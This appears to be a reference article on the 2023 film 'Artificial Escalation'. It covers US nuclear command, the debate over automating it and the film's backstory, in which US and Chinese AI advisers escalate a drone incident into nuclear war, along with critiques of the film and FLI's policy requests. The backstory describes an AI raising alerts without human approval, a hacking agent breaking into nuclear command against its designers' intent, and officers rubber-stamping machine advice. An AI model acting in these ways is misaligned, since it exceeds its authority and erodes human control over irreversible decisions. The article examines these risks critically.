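# Artificial Escalation: the 2023 film about AI in nuclear command and control

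## Before 2023: nuclear command and the argument over automating it

*Artificial Escalation* is a short fictional film about artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The company Space Film & VFX produced it, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 17 July 2023. The story is set in 2032, when the United States and China both use AI advisers in their military and nuclear command, and a stray drone near Taiwan leads to nuclear war. When the film was released, analysts, generals and a US government commission had been arguing for several years about how much of nuclear command a state could safely hand to software.

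### From detection to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, equipment and systems through which a president makes nuclear decisions and sends them to the forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that the American system has more than 250 components, which accumulated over decades without an overall design. The system has to meet two competing demands, which the Pentagon calls "always/never": the president's order must always get through, even during an attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

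In an attack, infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track it through the middle of its flight. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, assesses the danger to the homeland with Northern Command and makes a recommendation to the White House, according to Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* (2020). The president then confers with the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation.

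The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Advisers can counsel him, but neither they nor Congress can overrule an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The president picks from a book of prepared war plans in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close by, and proves his identity with codes on a card. The order then goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, estimated that land-based missiles would take two minutes to launch from that point and submarine missiles 15, with nobody able to reverse the order.

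A missile launched from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Detecting the attack, conferring about it and carrying out a launch would use up much of this time. Analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

That figure assumes that the president wants to launch on warning, which means firing once sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed to confirm it. American officials more often call this "launch under attack". Cold War planners wanted Soviet leaders to believe that even a massive surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. But the policy means that an irreversible decision may rest on sensor data alone. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president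 who could not launch so quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that prompt launch is one option among several, and that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the Biden administration's 2022 policies confirmed that presidents need not rely on the option, since US forces can withstand a first strike. As long as the option exists, though, somebody has to brief the president in time to use it, so the ten-minute limit remains.

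*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2020 study by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), listed only Russia and the United States as having deployed nuclear weapons that they could launch within minutes. China had an official policy of never using nuclear weapons first and kept its arsenal off permanent alert, although it could ready the weapons in less than a day. It was also reportedly moving away from storing warheads separately from their missiles as it built up its submarine force.

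### What Petrov knew

On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Senior officers held a threat conference while interceptor aircraft went on alert. The officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. A software simulation of an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. Seven months later, a failed computer chip caused another false warning, with missile counts that kept changing, and the raw data again revealed the error.

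Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel who supervised the system, cross-checked the intelligence with his team within minutes but could not establish whether the alarm was real. He still told his superiors that it was false, because he knew the system's technical limits and the attack seemed absurd to him: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He was right, as the satellite had misidentified what it detected.

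Petrov's job was assessment, and others above him would have had to decide on a launch, so the common claim that he saved the world may be too strong. A Russian expert at one of the SIPRI workshops behind the 2020 study remarked that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", and said that nuclear states guard against them by requiring several separate systems to agree. Still, the episode shows what a person needs in order to doubt a machine. Petrov had some idea, which didn't come from his screen, of how Oko could fail and how a real war would begin. An officer would find it harder to know how a system could fail if it had learned rules from data that even its engineers could not fully explain.

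### Warning, advice and authority

"AI in nuclear command" can refer to very different jobs, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller concluded that AI was neither all good nor all bad in this field and that each application had to be judged separately.

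Processing warning data is the least contentious job to automate. Software can combine satellite and radar signals, help distinguish real launches from false alarms, and search intelligence for signs that an adversary is preparing to attack. Boulanin and colleagues saw major promise in this, including that it could give commanders more time to decide. The US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) also endorsed AI for early warning and for checking one sensor's report against others, in a footnote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report.

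Authorising a launch is at the other extreme. The nearest historical case is Perimetr, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1985 and which Western writers call the Dead Hand. If someone had switched it on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff's war room had gone dead, it would begin the process of retaliation. According to Boulanin and colleagues, authority then passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, so a launch still required a person. The United States built no equivalent because it feared a malfunction.

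Decision support lies between the two. Software analyses the situation and recommends an action, but a human formally decides. The fictional system in the film does this job, which the usual safeguard does not restrict. The NSCAI urged the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise nuclear use and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. A government could keep that promise and still give its president a machine's recommendation and five minutes to consider it.

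### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Few people have argued in print for full machine authority. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) came closest in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article on the national-security site War on the Rocks. Their argument starts from shrinking warning times. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched ones to about 15. Russia and China, they wrote, were fielding or developing weapons that were faster or harder to detect, including stealthy cruise missiles on roundabout routes and hypersonic cruise missiles that might strike six minutes after launch. Deterrence depends on an adversary's belief that the United States will be able to "detect, decide, and direct" a response. An adversary that thinks it can strike before the United States completes those steps may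 be tempted to try.

They considered three other options before turning to AI. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before it retaliated. It could strike first on intelligence that an attack was coming, which they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could station fast missiles near its adversaries' borders, to put those countries under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control. This would fail if even one power, such as China, refused to take part.

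Their fourth option was an automated system. The president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, select among the approved responses and direct the forces. The two authors said openly that this went further than Perimetr, since the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the threat.

Lowther and McGiffin were more hesitant than their article's title suggests. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, called AI "no panacea" and noted that a program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practice nuclear war that way. They thought AI best suited to helping humans detect an attack and match it to a planned option, and conceded that this would ease the time problem only "to a small degree". That concession weakens their case considerably, because an AI that merely assists leaves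 the president with the same six minutes, and they were least confident that engineers could build the version that would avoid this time limit.

The argument for automation also assumes that leaders have no time to wait. If enough weapons and enough of the command system can survive an attack, leaders don't have to decide within six minutes. Nuclear-armed submarines exist largely to provide weapons that would survive, and Boulanin and colleagues reported that naval experts viewed the idea that AI-guided drones would soon expose them with "extreme scepticism". Lowther and McGiffin worried more about losing the leaders and communication links needed to give the order. That worry is reasonable, but it supports building sturdier links and command posts at least as well as it supports letting a machine decide.

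The proposal quickly drew replies. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summed it up for readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as giving AI control over the launch button. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) answered on War on the Rocks, which had published the proposal, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Boulanin and colleagues treated the original proposal as a notable exception to a general agreement among nuclear experts that machine learning should stay out of command and control. They objected partly on practical grounds, arguing that rule-based programs could already automate whatever a state wished to automate, and that learned systems were too unpredictable for the task.

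### The risks on the other side

The SIPRI study sorts the dangers by how specific they are to nuclear weapons. AI in general is unpredictable, unreliable when it acts on its own, and vulnerable to hacking and to poisoned data. Military use adds a faster pace of war, misreadings of what an opponent can do or intends, weaker human control over force, and the spread of the technology to non-state groups. The study's concerns about nuclear forces are a stronger temptation to strike first, accidental or inadvertent escalation, and an arms race in which states field systems before testing them properly.

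Speed links many of these. Commanders adopt AI to understand a situation sooner and gain time, but when both sides do so, the fighting speeds up and the time is lost again, which creates demand for still more automation. The NSCAI similarly warned that AI would probably increase the pace of warfare across the board, "reducing the time and space available for de-escalatory ...". *‘Artificial Escalation’*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay accompanying the film, quotes that sentence. The commission and SIPRI disagree here with Lowther and McGiffin, who hold that missiles shrink the time available and AI may give some back. If AI shrinks it too, automating the response treats the problem with one of its causes. Both effects could be real, and nobody in this debate had measured either.

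Less time also makes people worse supervisors of machines. Boulanin and colleagues described three ways in which supervision fails, and two of them had already killed people:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Some workshop participants expected it to grow with the quality of the machine, because operators would see less need to check a warning system that was usually right.
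- Operators can also trust a machine too little. The authors put the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, in this category.
- A person who has been watching an automated system may be unable to grasp the situation in time when something goes wrong. American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq for this reason.

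Any system meant to predict a nuclear attack would also be difficult to train. No one has carried out such an attack since 1945, so its designers would have to use wargames and simulations, with their own assumptions about the enemy built in.

The SIPRI workshops also considered a situation similar to the film's opening, in which one side misreads the other's unmanned vehicle. Participants thought this was unlikely to lead to nuclear war between China and the United States, at least as relations then stood. When China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016, it returned the drone about a week later, and relations did not suffer much. One American participant thought drones might even lower the stakes, since losing one is far less serious for a government than losing a crew. More generally, the workshop paper describes AI alone as an unlikely trigger for nuclear use, with political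 tension and poor communication mattering at least as much.

The NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and expected the weapons to bring substantial military benefit. It admitted that no one could verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but thought the promise worth having because a state that trusts its rivals not to automate has less reason to do so itself. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* ranked the call for this promise among the commission's most dramatic recommendations, although the commission was only asking Washington to affirm its existing policy.

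### JADC2

While this debate went on, the Pentagon was developing Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, a plan to connect the sensors of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force in a single network. The services had traditionally built tactical networks that could not exchange data with one another. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) recounts that officials compared the goal to Uber. Just as the app matches a passenger with a driver, JADC2 would use AI to identify a target and recommend the best weapon to attack it. Officials argued that commanders in future wars might have to make decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds. At the time, commanders planned air operations three or four days ahead.

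This was decision support for conventional war, but it was linked to the nuclear system. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and previously head of Strategic Command, told Breaking Defense in 2020 that JADC2 and NC3 were "intertwined". He said NC3 would run partly on elements of JADC2 and partly on separate channels, because of the unique nature of the nuclear business. Two years later, his successor at Strategic Command wanted the nuclear side to benefit from spending on conventional networks, which could offer it redundancy, according to C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022). The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of replacing the old nuclear systems at $77 billion for 2019 to 2028.

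The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) left the extent of the connection vague. It lists integration with nuclear command as one of five lines of effort but covers it in a single sentence, qualified by "where appropriate". It gives more detail about speed. AI would help commanders decide faster, and the new tools would require "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions that leaders grant in advance and that take effect when a specified event occurs. Lowther and McGiffin had proposed much the same arrangement for nuclear retaliation, but the strategy does not extend it to nuclear weapons.

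The existing technology was also far less advanced than the film's. Parts of the missile force still used 3.5-inch floppy disks in 2020. Some analysts doubted that anyone could field a network as ambitious as JADC2 despite enemy jamming, and others asked how much of a role it would leave for people if it had to work in real time. The US military said it would keep humans involved throughout, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that commanders might act on recommendations without understanding the information or process that produced them.

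## July 2023: how the war in the film begins and spreads

The commanders in *Artificial Escalation* act on a machine's recommendations without understanding what produced them. According to FLI's page about the film, American, Chinese and Taiwanese officers find that their new operating system has sped everything up, leaving them little time to work out what is happening and even less to stop it. FLI based the film on a longer account, which it published as a ten-page companion document, *Artificial Escalation: The Backstory*. The backstory times the events to the minute, and in places to the second, and cites research for many of them. The details below come from the backstory and may not all appear in the film.

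Space Film & VFX, a company in Manchester, made *Slaughterbots*, a viral 2017 film about AI weapons that attack without human intervention. According to Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots*, the company then made a sequel for FLI to press the United Nations to ban such weapons that target people. *Artificial Escalation* is set in the same fictional world, where Stratoenergetics, the company that built the slaughterbots, now sells the Pentagon an AI adviser.

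Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, told TIME that the film illustrates how AI could "fuel escalation faster than humans can independently assess, signal intentions, and de-escalate". His description fits the first quarter of an hour of the backstory well, but it fits the next hour, when most of the irreversible decisions are made, much less well.

### How TLDR works

In March 2027 Stratoenergetics wins a contract to add a decision-support layer to JADC2 (spelled "JDAC2" in the backstory). The product is called TLDR, internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". Its engineers train it on simulations of the command network and compare its advice with that of a team of human experts until the two closely agree. The finished system is far faster than the experts. By 2030 it is in full use, and it performs well in several tense incidents near Taiwan.

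The engineers could compare TLDR with the experts only in situations that somebody had thought to simulate, so the agreement shows only that TLDR can reproduce the experts' answers to familiar problems. Each routine incident then gives officers another reason to trust it, but doesn't test it on anything like a nuclear crisis.

Two design choices matter more than the training. TLDR can raise alert levels without asking anyone, because its designers regard this as "just" a precaution. They also programmed it to over-react whenever its proposed action would not directly kill people, reasoning that a human operator can always override it. This makes some sense, because a warning system that misses a real attack does more harm than one that gives false alarms, provided somebody checks the alarms. But an adversary can detect a higher alert level and has no way of knowing that the software over-reacts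 by design.

In the backstory, China has meanwhile built a similar adviser, TLDR-China, on a different architecture, and has integrated AI into its command network even more thoroughly. TLDR-China draws partly on "knowledge graphs", structured sets of facts that experts have written down, including facts about how the United States would begin a nuclear war.

### From a stray drone to DEFCON 2

At 2:18 a.m. US Mountain Time on 26 October 2032, mid-afternoon in China, a Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR correctly identifies it as an unpiloted aircraft that could carry weapons, and offers Taiwan's commanders several responses. They choose to shoot it down. Chinese officers had noticed the drone was off course and tried to warn the other side, but did not get through in time. A note in the backstory cites *Algorithms and Influence* (2022)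 for evidence that military strategists are less forgiving of an opponent's errors when they are made by AI than when they are made by humans.

China's commanders consider the shoot-down an overreaction and want to respond. Their cyber command has been looking for an excuse to test an AI hacking agent, which has learned by trial and error to break into a network and spread to adjoining ones. Someone has added this test to TLDR-China's list of priorities, so the system recommends what the commanders' own colleagues wanted, even though it would not otherwise have been the top option.

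The attack enters Taiwan's network and does little damage there. But Taiwan's network connects to JADC2, which connects to American NC3. In the film, Washington has publicly denied that second link, though the real Pentagon has been more open about it. The agent's designers had discouraged it from entering nuclear systems but had not hard-coded a ban. It rates nuclear command as a more important target than conventional command, so it tries especially hard to get in, and succeeds by sending a carefully crafted fax to a machine in Nebraska.

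At 2:27, American software detects the intrusion. TLDR sends an urgent request for a heightened alert to Cheyenne Mountain, the complex of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The operator there accepts it. The next exchange lasts 24 seconds, from 2:28:13 to 2:28:37, and no human approves any part of it.

1. A Chinese AI agent that monitors American nuclear command responds to the change by going onto a higher alert itself.
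2. An American system that monitors Chinese nuclear command detects this. TLDR raises the readiness of American and Taiwanese missile defences.
3. China's threat-assessment software matches the move to an entry in its knowledge graph, according to which the United States would ready its missile defences early in a first strike. Commands go out to harden China's fixed missile sites and relocate its mobile missiles.
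4. American monitors register those commands almost before anything has moved. The Chinese procedure for protecting nuclear forces also has a software component, which starts sending out fake data and poisoning the data that American AI systems use.

The entry in the knowledge graph is wrong. American plans call for readying missile defences only late in a crisis, to avoid alarming China. The Chinese experts did not know this, and the Americans, despite their own plans, had allowed TLDR to ready the defences automatically. An officer on either side might have caught the mistake, given a few minutes and some knowledge of the other country's plans. Instead, each side takes the other's precautions as evidence of a threat, and the alert level rises although neither government has decided anything.

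The fake data then reaches TLDR. Its feeds from ships, satellites, radars and social media contradict one another in ways that never occurred in training, and the resulting error messages describe the sensors as "blinded" and "compromised", which an officer would naturally take to mean enemy action. TLDR also requests approval for "automatic cyberdefenses", some of which are really attacks. By 2:32, Chinese commanders can see these attacks coming from both the United States and Taiwan.

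TLDR now recommends DEFCON 2, one step below the highest American alert. Its operator passes the recommendation on, and the officers above accept it with "surprisingly little pushback", as if it were an order. FLI writes in the backstory that the designers should have made TLDR report that it was far outside its training and request guidance. That would have helped, but only if TLDR could recognise that the situation was unfamiliar.

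Chinese operators accept two recommendations from TLDR-China. One is a steadily escalating cyberoffensive against Taiwan. The other is to move a secret fleet of small underwater drones closer to the American missile submarines they are following. Officials at several levels in both countries try to contact their counterparts, but with no channels set up before the crisis and almost no trust in each other, they do not establish reliable communication.

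### The Nebraska and the missiles

American monitors pick up the signal to the drones, and the submarine fleet receives a warning. At 2:42 the USS Nebraska, which carries 162 nuclear warheads, detects a small vehicle approaching at close range. Its officers fire a decoy torpedo because they judge that a live one could damage their own submarine at that distance.

The drone, A231, must not engage a missile submarine without a specific coded order, and it must avoid capture, by self-destruction if necessary. As the decoy closes in, A231 steers towards the submarine, arms its payload and blows itself up. The explosion breaches the Nebraska's hull and kills the whole crew. A231 has broken neither rule, since nothing in its programming treats self-destruction beside a submarine as an attack on the vessel. This is the backstory's best technical detail, because the fault doesn't depend on exotic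 AI and could be made by any designer who writes two sensible rules separately.

The drones report home only periodically, so China's commanders do not know that the Nebraska has sunk. In Washington, the National Security Council is aware of the sinking and debates furiously. A Chinese first strike makes little sense to its members, but they feel they must respond to the loss of a nuclear-armed submarine. US cyber command offers new AI tools that could disable some of China's land-based missiles, and the president approves their use because he considers it measured and proportionate. The operation grounds 176 warheads. FLI's references for this step include Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

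By now the two governments are responding to different events. An American official who knows about the Nebraska would see the sabotage as a restrained reply. A Chinese officer who has heard nothing about a submarine would see 176 warheads fail without any obvious provocation, and a first strike might begin the same way. China has 376 land-based warheads left in service, which implies that it has lost the use of about a third of its land-based warheads.

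The cyberoffensive against Taiwan has meanwhile alarmed the island's commanders, who loosen their rules for opening fire and shoot down several more drones. Chinese planes attack air-defence batteries on the coast. Taiwan is convinced that the long-feared war has come and launches 34 American-made cruise missiles at mainland bases at about 3:30. All carry conventional warheads, but missiles of this type can also carry nuclear ones, and the United States, which supplied them in 2031, has allowed no inspections.

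China detects some of the missiles and, given the sabotage, concludes that the United States is trying to kill its leaders and destroy much of its arsenal, perhaps hoping that missile defences will stop whatever survives. At 3:51, 93 minutes after the drone came down, China begins launching its 376 remaining land-based warheads at military targets and cities. American sensors detect the launch at 3:52. By 3:55 the United States is launching 345 warheads on land-based missiles and 354 from its two remaining submarines in the Pacific. The submarine launch is implausibly fast, given Bruce Blair's estimate that submarines would need 15 minutes from the president's order.

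### Which steps needed AI

| Time (a.m.) | Step | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 | Taiwan shoots down the drone | Taiwanese commanders, from TLDR's options |
| 2:22–2:26 | China launches its cyberattack | Chinese commanders, on TLDR-China's proposal |
| 2:26 | The attack spreads into American NC3 | Software |
| 2:27 | The US goes to a heightened alert | A NORAD operator, at TLDR's request |
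| 2:28 | Missile forces and missile defences change posture; China sends out fake data | Software |
| 2:32 | The US moves to DEFCON 2 | American officers, on TLDR's recommendation |
| 2:32–2:41 | Chinese drones close in on US submarines | Chinese operators, on TLDR-China's recommendation |
| 2:43 | A231 blows up beside the Nebraska | Software, after the crew fired a decoy |
| 2:50–3:15 | The US sabotages 176 warheads | The president, on cyber command's proposal |
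| About 3:30 | Taiwan fires 34 cruise missiles | Taiwanese forces, following an existing war plan |
| 3:51 | China launches | Chinese leaders, on warning |
| 3:55 | The US launches | American leaders |

People order the nuclear launches. Neither TLDR nor TLDR-China has the authority to fire a nuclear weapon, and in the backstory neither recommends firing one. The backstory doesn't mention either adviser after about 2:41, more than an hour before the first launch. From then on, AI appears only in the underwater drone and the sabotage tools. Both governments could have made and kept the promise that the NSCAI wanted and still fought this war.

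The pace also varies more than Tegmark's description implies. No person could have followed the exchange at 2:28, but the debate over the Nebraska and the sabotage that follows take 25 minutes, and the cruise missiles need 30 to 90 minutes to reach their targets. According to the backstory, this would be "plenty of time" for Taiwan or the United States to explain that the missiles are conventional, if they had a line to Beijing and anyone there believed them. By this stage the leaders lack accurate information more than they lack time. AI contributes to this through the faked data and the drone that doesn't report what it has done.

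Three other conditions have nothing to do with AI. China has adopted launch on warning, the missiles are dual-capable, and the two governments have no trusted hotline. *Hollywood Talks AI*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter that announced the film, lists five causes of the catastrophe: accidental escalation at machine speed, AI integrated too deeply, humans who give away too much control, confusion between real and fake, and an arms race. The list omits these three conditions, although FLI discusses them openly in the backstory and calls both the new Chinese policy and the refusal of inspections unwise.

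If China had kept its older no-first-use posture, it could have waited for the cruise missiles to land and found that they were conventional. Inspections in 2031 might have settled the question a year earlier. With a working hotline, Beijing could have told Washington that nobody there had ordered an attack on the Nebraska, though a president who had just lost a submarine might not have believed it. Changing any one of these conditions would probably have prevented the launch at 3:51, but there would still have been a serious conventional war.

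Without AI, the crisis might never have got that far. Participants in SIPRI's workshops doubted that a lost drone would lead to nuclear war. In the backstory, software escalates such an incident until two nuclear forces are on alert in just over ten minutes, and then sinks a submarine that no one meant to attack. People could have reached the same point on their own, but more slowly and with more chances to stop.

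### The death toll

After further strikes and counter-strikes, 1,023 warheads reach their targets in China and the United States. Several hundred million people in North America and Asia die within a week from blast, radiation and fallout, and electromagnetic pulses knock out almost every power grid in the northern hemisphere. Over the next five years soot from the fires blocks sunlight, and average temperatures in farming regions fall by 8°C. Food production drops to 27% of its pre-war level, "leaving nearly 8 billion people worldwide to starve".

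FLI cites a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues for this part of the story, but the study's worst case was lower. The researchers estimated that more than 5 billion people would die of hunger after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, according to *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022). Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes the same 5 billion as "on the brink of death", which is slightly different from saying they would die.

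A growing population explains only part of the gap. The study used data from 2010, when the world had 6.7 billion people, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions* (2022). Five billion was therefore about three-quarters of humanity, and the same share of even 9 billion people would be 6.7 billion. The study also modeled a war between the two countries that own most of the world's nuclear weapons, about 11,100 of roughly 12,500 according to *Extinction of the human species*. China's arsenal in the backstory is far smaller than Russia's.

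The figure also doesn't follow easily from the backstory's own numbers. If food production fell to 27% of its pre-war level, that could still feed more than 2 billion people on a pre-war diet, and more on a smaller one. Hoarding and the collapse of transport could push the toll well above that from the smaller harvest alone, but the backstory doesn't include that argument. The claim on FLI's film page that nuclear winter "could kill 2 in 3 people on Earth", or about 6 billion out of 9 billion, is closer to the study.

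Even the lower figure depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, which climate modellers disagree about. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the estimates by Xia and colleagues with those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict that the fires would produce less soot, spread it less widely and affect the climate less. If Reisner and colleagues are right, far fewer people would starve, but several hundred million would still die in the first week.

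## 2023 to 2026: reception, FLI's policy message and what governments agreed

FLI released *Artificial Escalation* on 17 July 2023, one day before the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Max Tegmark told TIME that FLI made the film then because global leaders were considering how AI could threaten international peace and security. According to FLI's newsletter, Secretary-General António Guterres said at the meeting that humans need to keep control over nuclear weapons, and he called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. Neither statement dealt specifically with software that only advises commanders, the kind the film depicts.

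### The essay in the Bulletin

Tegmark and two FLI colleagues, Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky, set out the argument behind the film in their essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They call adding AI to NC3 "a terrible idea" and give five reasons.

The essay begins with what happens when two such systems meet. Each might pass every test its owner can devise, yet the two could still push each other to extremes. The example given is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and American share prices plunged. The essay puts the loss at "trillions of dollars" in under an hour. The usual estimate is nearer one trillion, and prices recovered most of it the same day. American regulators later reported that the recovery began after an automatic mechanism had paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. That pause supports the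 essay's argument better than the size of the loss does, because nobody can pause two rival nuclear commands the way a stock exchange can stop all its traders at once.

Their second reason is the lack of real training data. Neither side knows everything its opponent can do, so designers have to invent data, which will have gaps. In the film's backstory, China's mistaken belief about American missile defences is one such gap. The third reason is that networked systems are vulnerable to hacking and poisoned data, and a failure in one part can spread to the rest. They apply this to every nuclear state, since a careful government is still in danger if a rival's system fails.

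The fourth reason is that AI-made misinformation already makes it harder to tell what is real, and the authors expect trusted channels between adversaries to disappear as machines replace contact between people. This is the least convincing of the five reasons. Rivals kept such channels open during earlier disinformation campaigns, as the authors point out, and officials can still talk to their counterparts after a government automates its analysis.

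The last is officers' deference to the system. To reject a recommendation, an officer needs to understand the situation and how the system reached its conclusion. Even the designers of current AI cannot fully explain how it reaches its conclusions, so an officer under stress is unlikely to work this out.

These reasons lead to the essay's main claim, that the most realistic way for people to lose control of AI is to give it up "willingly under the illusion that they still have it". People usually imagine instead that the AI turns on them or that someone malicious uses it. Control can be lost in this way without any change in the rules. An officer still approves each step, but with less and less thought, and the official record looks the same as if he had weighed every recommendation. This also makes the claim hard to check. A competent officer would agree with a good adviser most of the time,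 so a high rate of agreement proves little. An investigator would have to insert wrong recommendations and count how many the officers rejected.

The essay opens with the film's premise that both powers adopted AI to give their commanders better intelligence and more time, but it never discusses whether AI could do that. Boulanin and colleagues thought it could, at least in early warning. The essay also calls AI in the "critical functions" of command reckless without listing those functions, so it is unclear whether this criticism covers software that only filters out false alarms.

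TIME put to Tegmark the objection that the military could adopt enough guardrails to keep AI from deciding who lives and dies. He replied first that the US government opposed a treaty that would force its adversaries to adopt the same guardrails, which is more a reason to want a treaty than to doubt guardrails. His second reply, that guardrails would do nothing about hacking or uncertainty over what is true, is the strongest, because a person who approves every step can still act on faked data. Third, he said that nominal human involvement does not amount to meaningful control, "as we saw in the film", but this treats a story that FLI commissioned as evidence.

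### What FLI asked Washington to do

FLI turned the argument into specific requests on 14 November 2023. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, define "artificial escalation" as a kind of inadvertent escalation in which each side's AI reacts to moves or information that come from the other side's AI instead of from human judgment, so that the conflict feeds itself. A footnote refers readers to the film for a dramatised account. They recommend that the United States:

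- prohibit AI in the highest-risk military decisions, or restrict it very tightly, with meaningful human control at each step and not only at the end;
- require meaningful human control by law for any potentially lethal force, including conventional force;
- renounce nuclear first strikes and expand its crisis hotlines with adversaries;
- lead other countries in setting standards, and strengthen the existing treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons;
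- audit and stress-test military AI before buying it, even for non-nuclear uses, because a failure elsewhere can spread to NC3;
- fund research on keeping military decisions at human speed and on verifying that intelligence is genuine.

They also want the government to audit and license advanced civilian AI, which could be used to spread disinformation or attack command systems.

Chaudhry and Klein ask for a new law on lethal force because the Pentagon's rule, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". They fear that officials could read this as allowing very little judgment, or could rewrite the directive.

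Three conditions in the backstory have nothing to do with AI. The requested hotlines would address one of them, but the list doesn't cover the other two, launch on warning and dual-capable missiles. Control "at each step" would also have made a difference, mainly by slowing the exchange. If an officer had needed to approve every change of posture, the exchange would have taken many minutes instead of 24 seconds, even if he had approved every change.

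One claim in the brief is too strong. Chaudhry and Klein write that a person is unlikely to contradict an AI system that reports an enemy launch, whether or not it is right. Petrov did contradict a computer system that reported one, although that system, Oko, was simpler than an AI system and he knew its faults.

### A small audience and an older argument

Few people outside FLI wrote about the film. Only the first two questions in TIME's interview with Tegmark concerned the film and its subject, and the rest were about AI in general. The Bulletin featured the film prominently, but FLI's leaders wrote the accompanying essay. A post about the film on Scanalyst, a web forum, drew one reply, which called the scenario "entirely plausible". There are few independent reviews by film critics or nuclear specialists, and little sign that teachers or military staffs have used the film. There is too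 little evidence to judge whether it changed anyone's mind.

*Slaughterbots* had a much livelier reception. By the time Prolific North reported on it, the film had drawn more than 400,000 YouTube views and inspired stories in several national newspapers. It also provoked a serious argument about whether campaigners should use fiction this way.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, criticised FLI's earlier film Slaughterbots in IEEE Spectrum magazine in December 2017. He accepted that the basic technology was close, but disputed the film's assumptions about how small armed drones would lead to catastrophe: that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep them away from terrorists, and that terrorists could then coordinate huge attacks. Scharre thought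 these ranged from doubtful to fanciful, and that a frightening film was a poor way to start a policy discussion.

A month later, Aguirre, Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ariel Conn of FLI replied in the same magazine. They argued that states and manufacturers had a reason to mass-produce such drones, which would be cheap and easy to use in large numbers, and that nobody should rely on defences that did not yet exist. They also argued that a treaty could stop factories from building the weapons by the million, even if it could not stop every amateur.

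Scharre's objection also applies to *Artificial Escalation*, since a chain of events can be unlikely even when each link is possible. People are bad at noticing this. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Those who read about a break following a Russian invasion of Poland rated it as more likely than others rated a break with no cause given, although the second possibility includes the first. A film adds far more detail, and each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable.

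The makers can reasonably answer that no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so anyone who wants to think about one has to invent it, as military planners do in every wargame. FLI also improved on its handling of the first film by publishing the second film's backstory with references, so a critic can dispute a particular step. The references cannot show that the whole chain of events is likely, but a story can reveal a weakness, such as a machine that raises alert levels without human approval, even if the war it leads to never happens.

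### Promises about launch, 2023 and 2024

The first government measure came before the film, and there is no evidence that the film influenced any of the later ones. Most of the measures limit who or what may order a nuclear launch, so they don't restrict AI advisers like TLDR.

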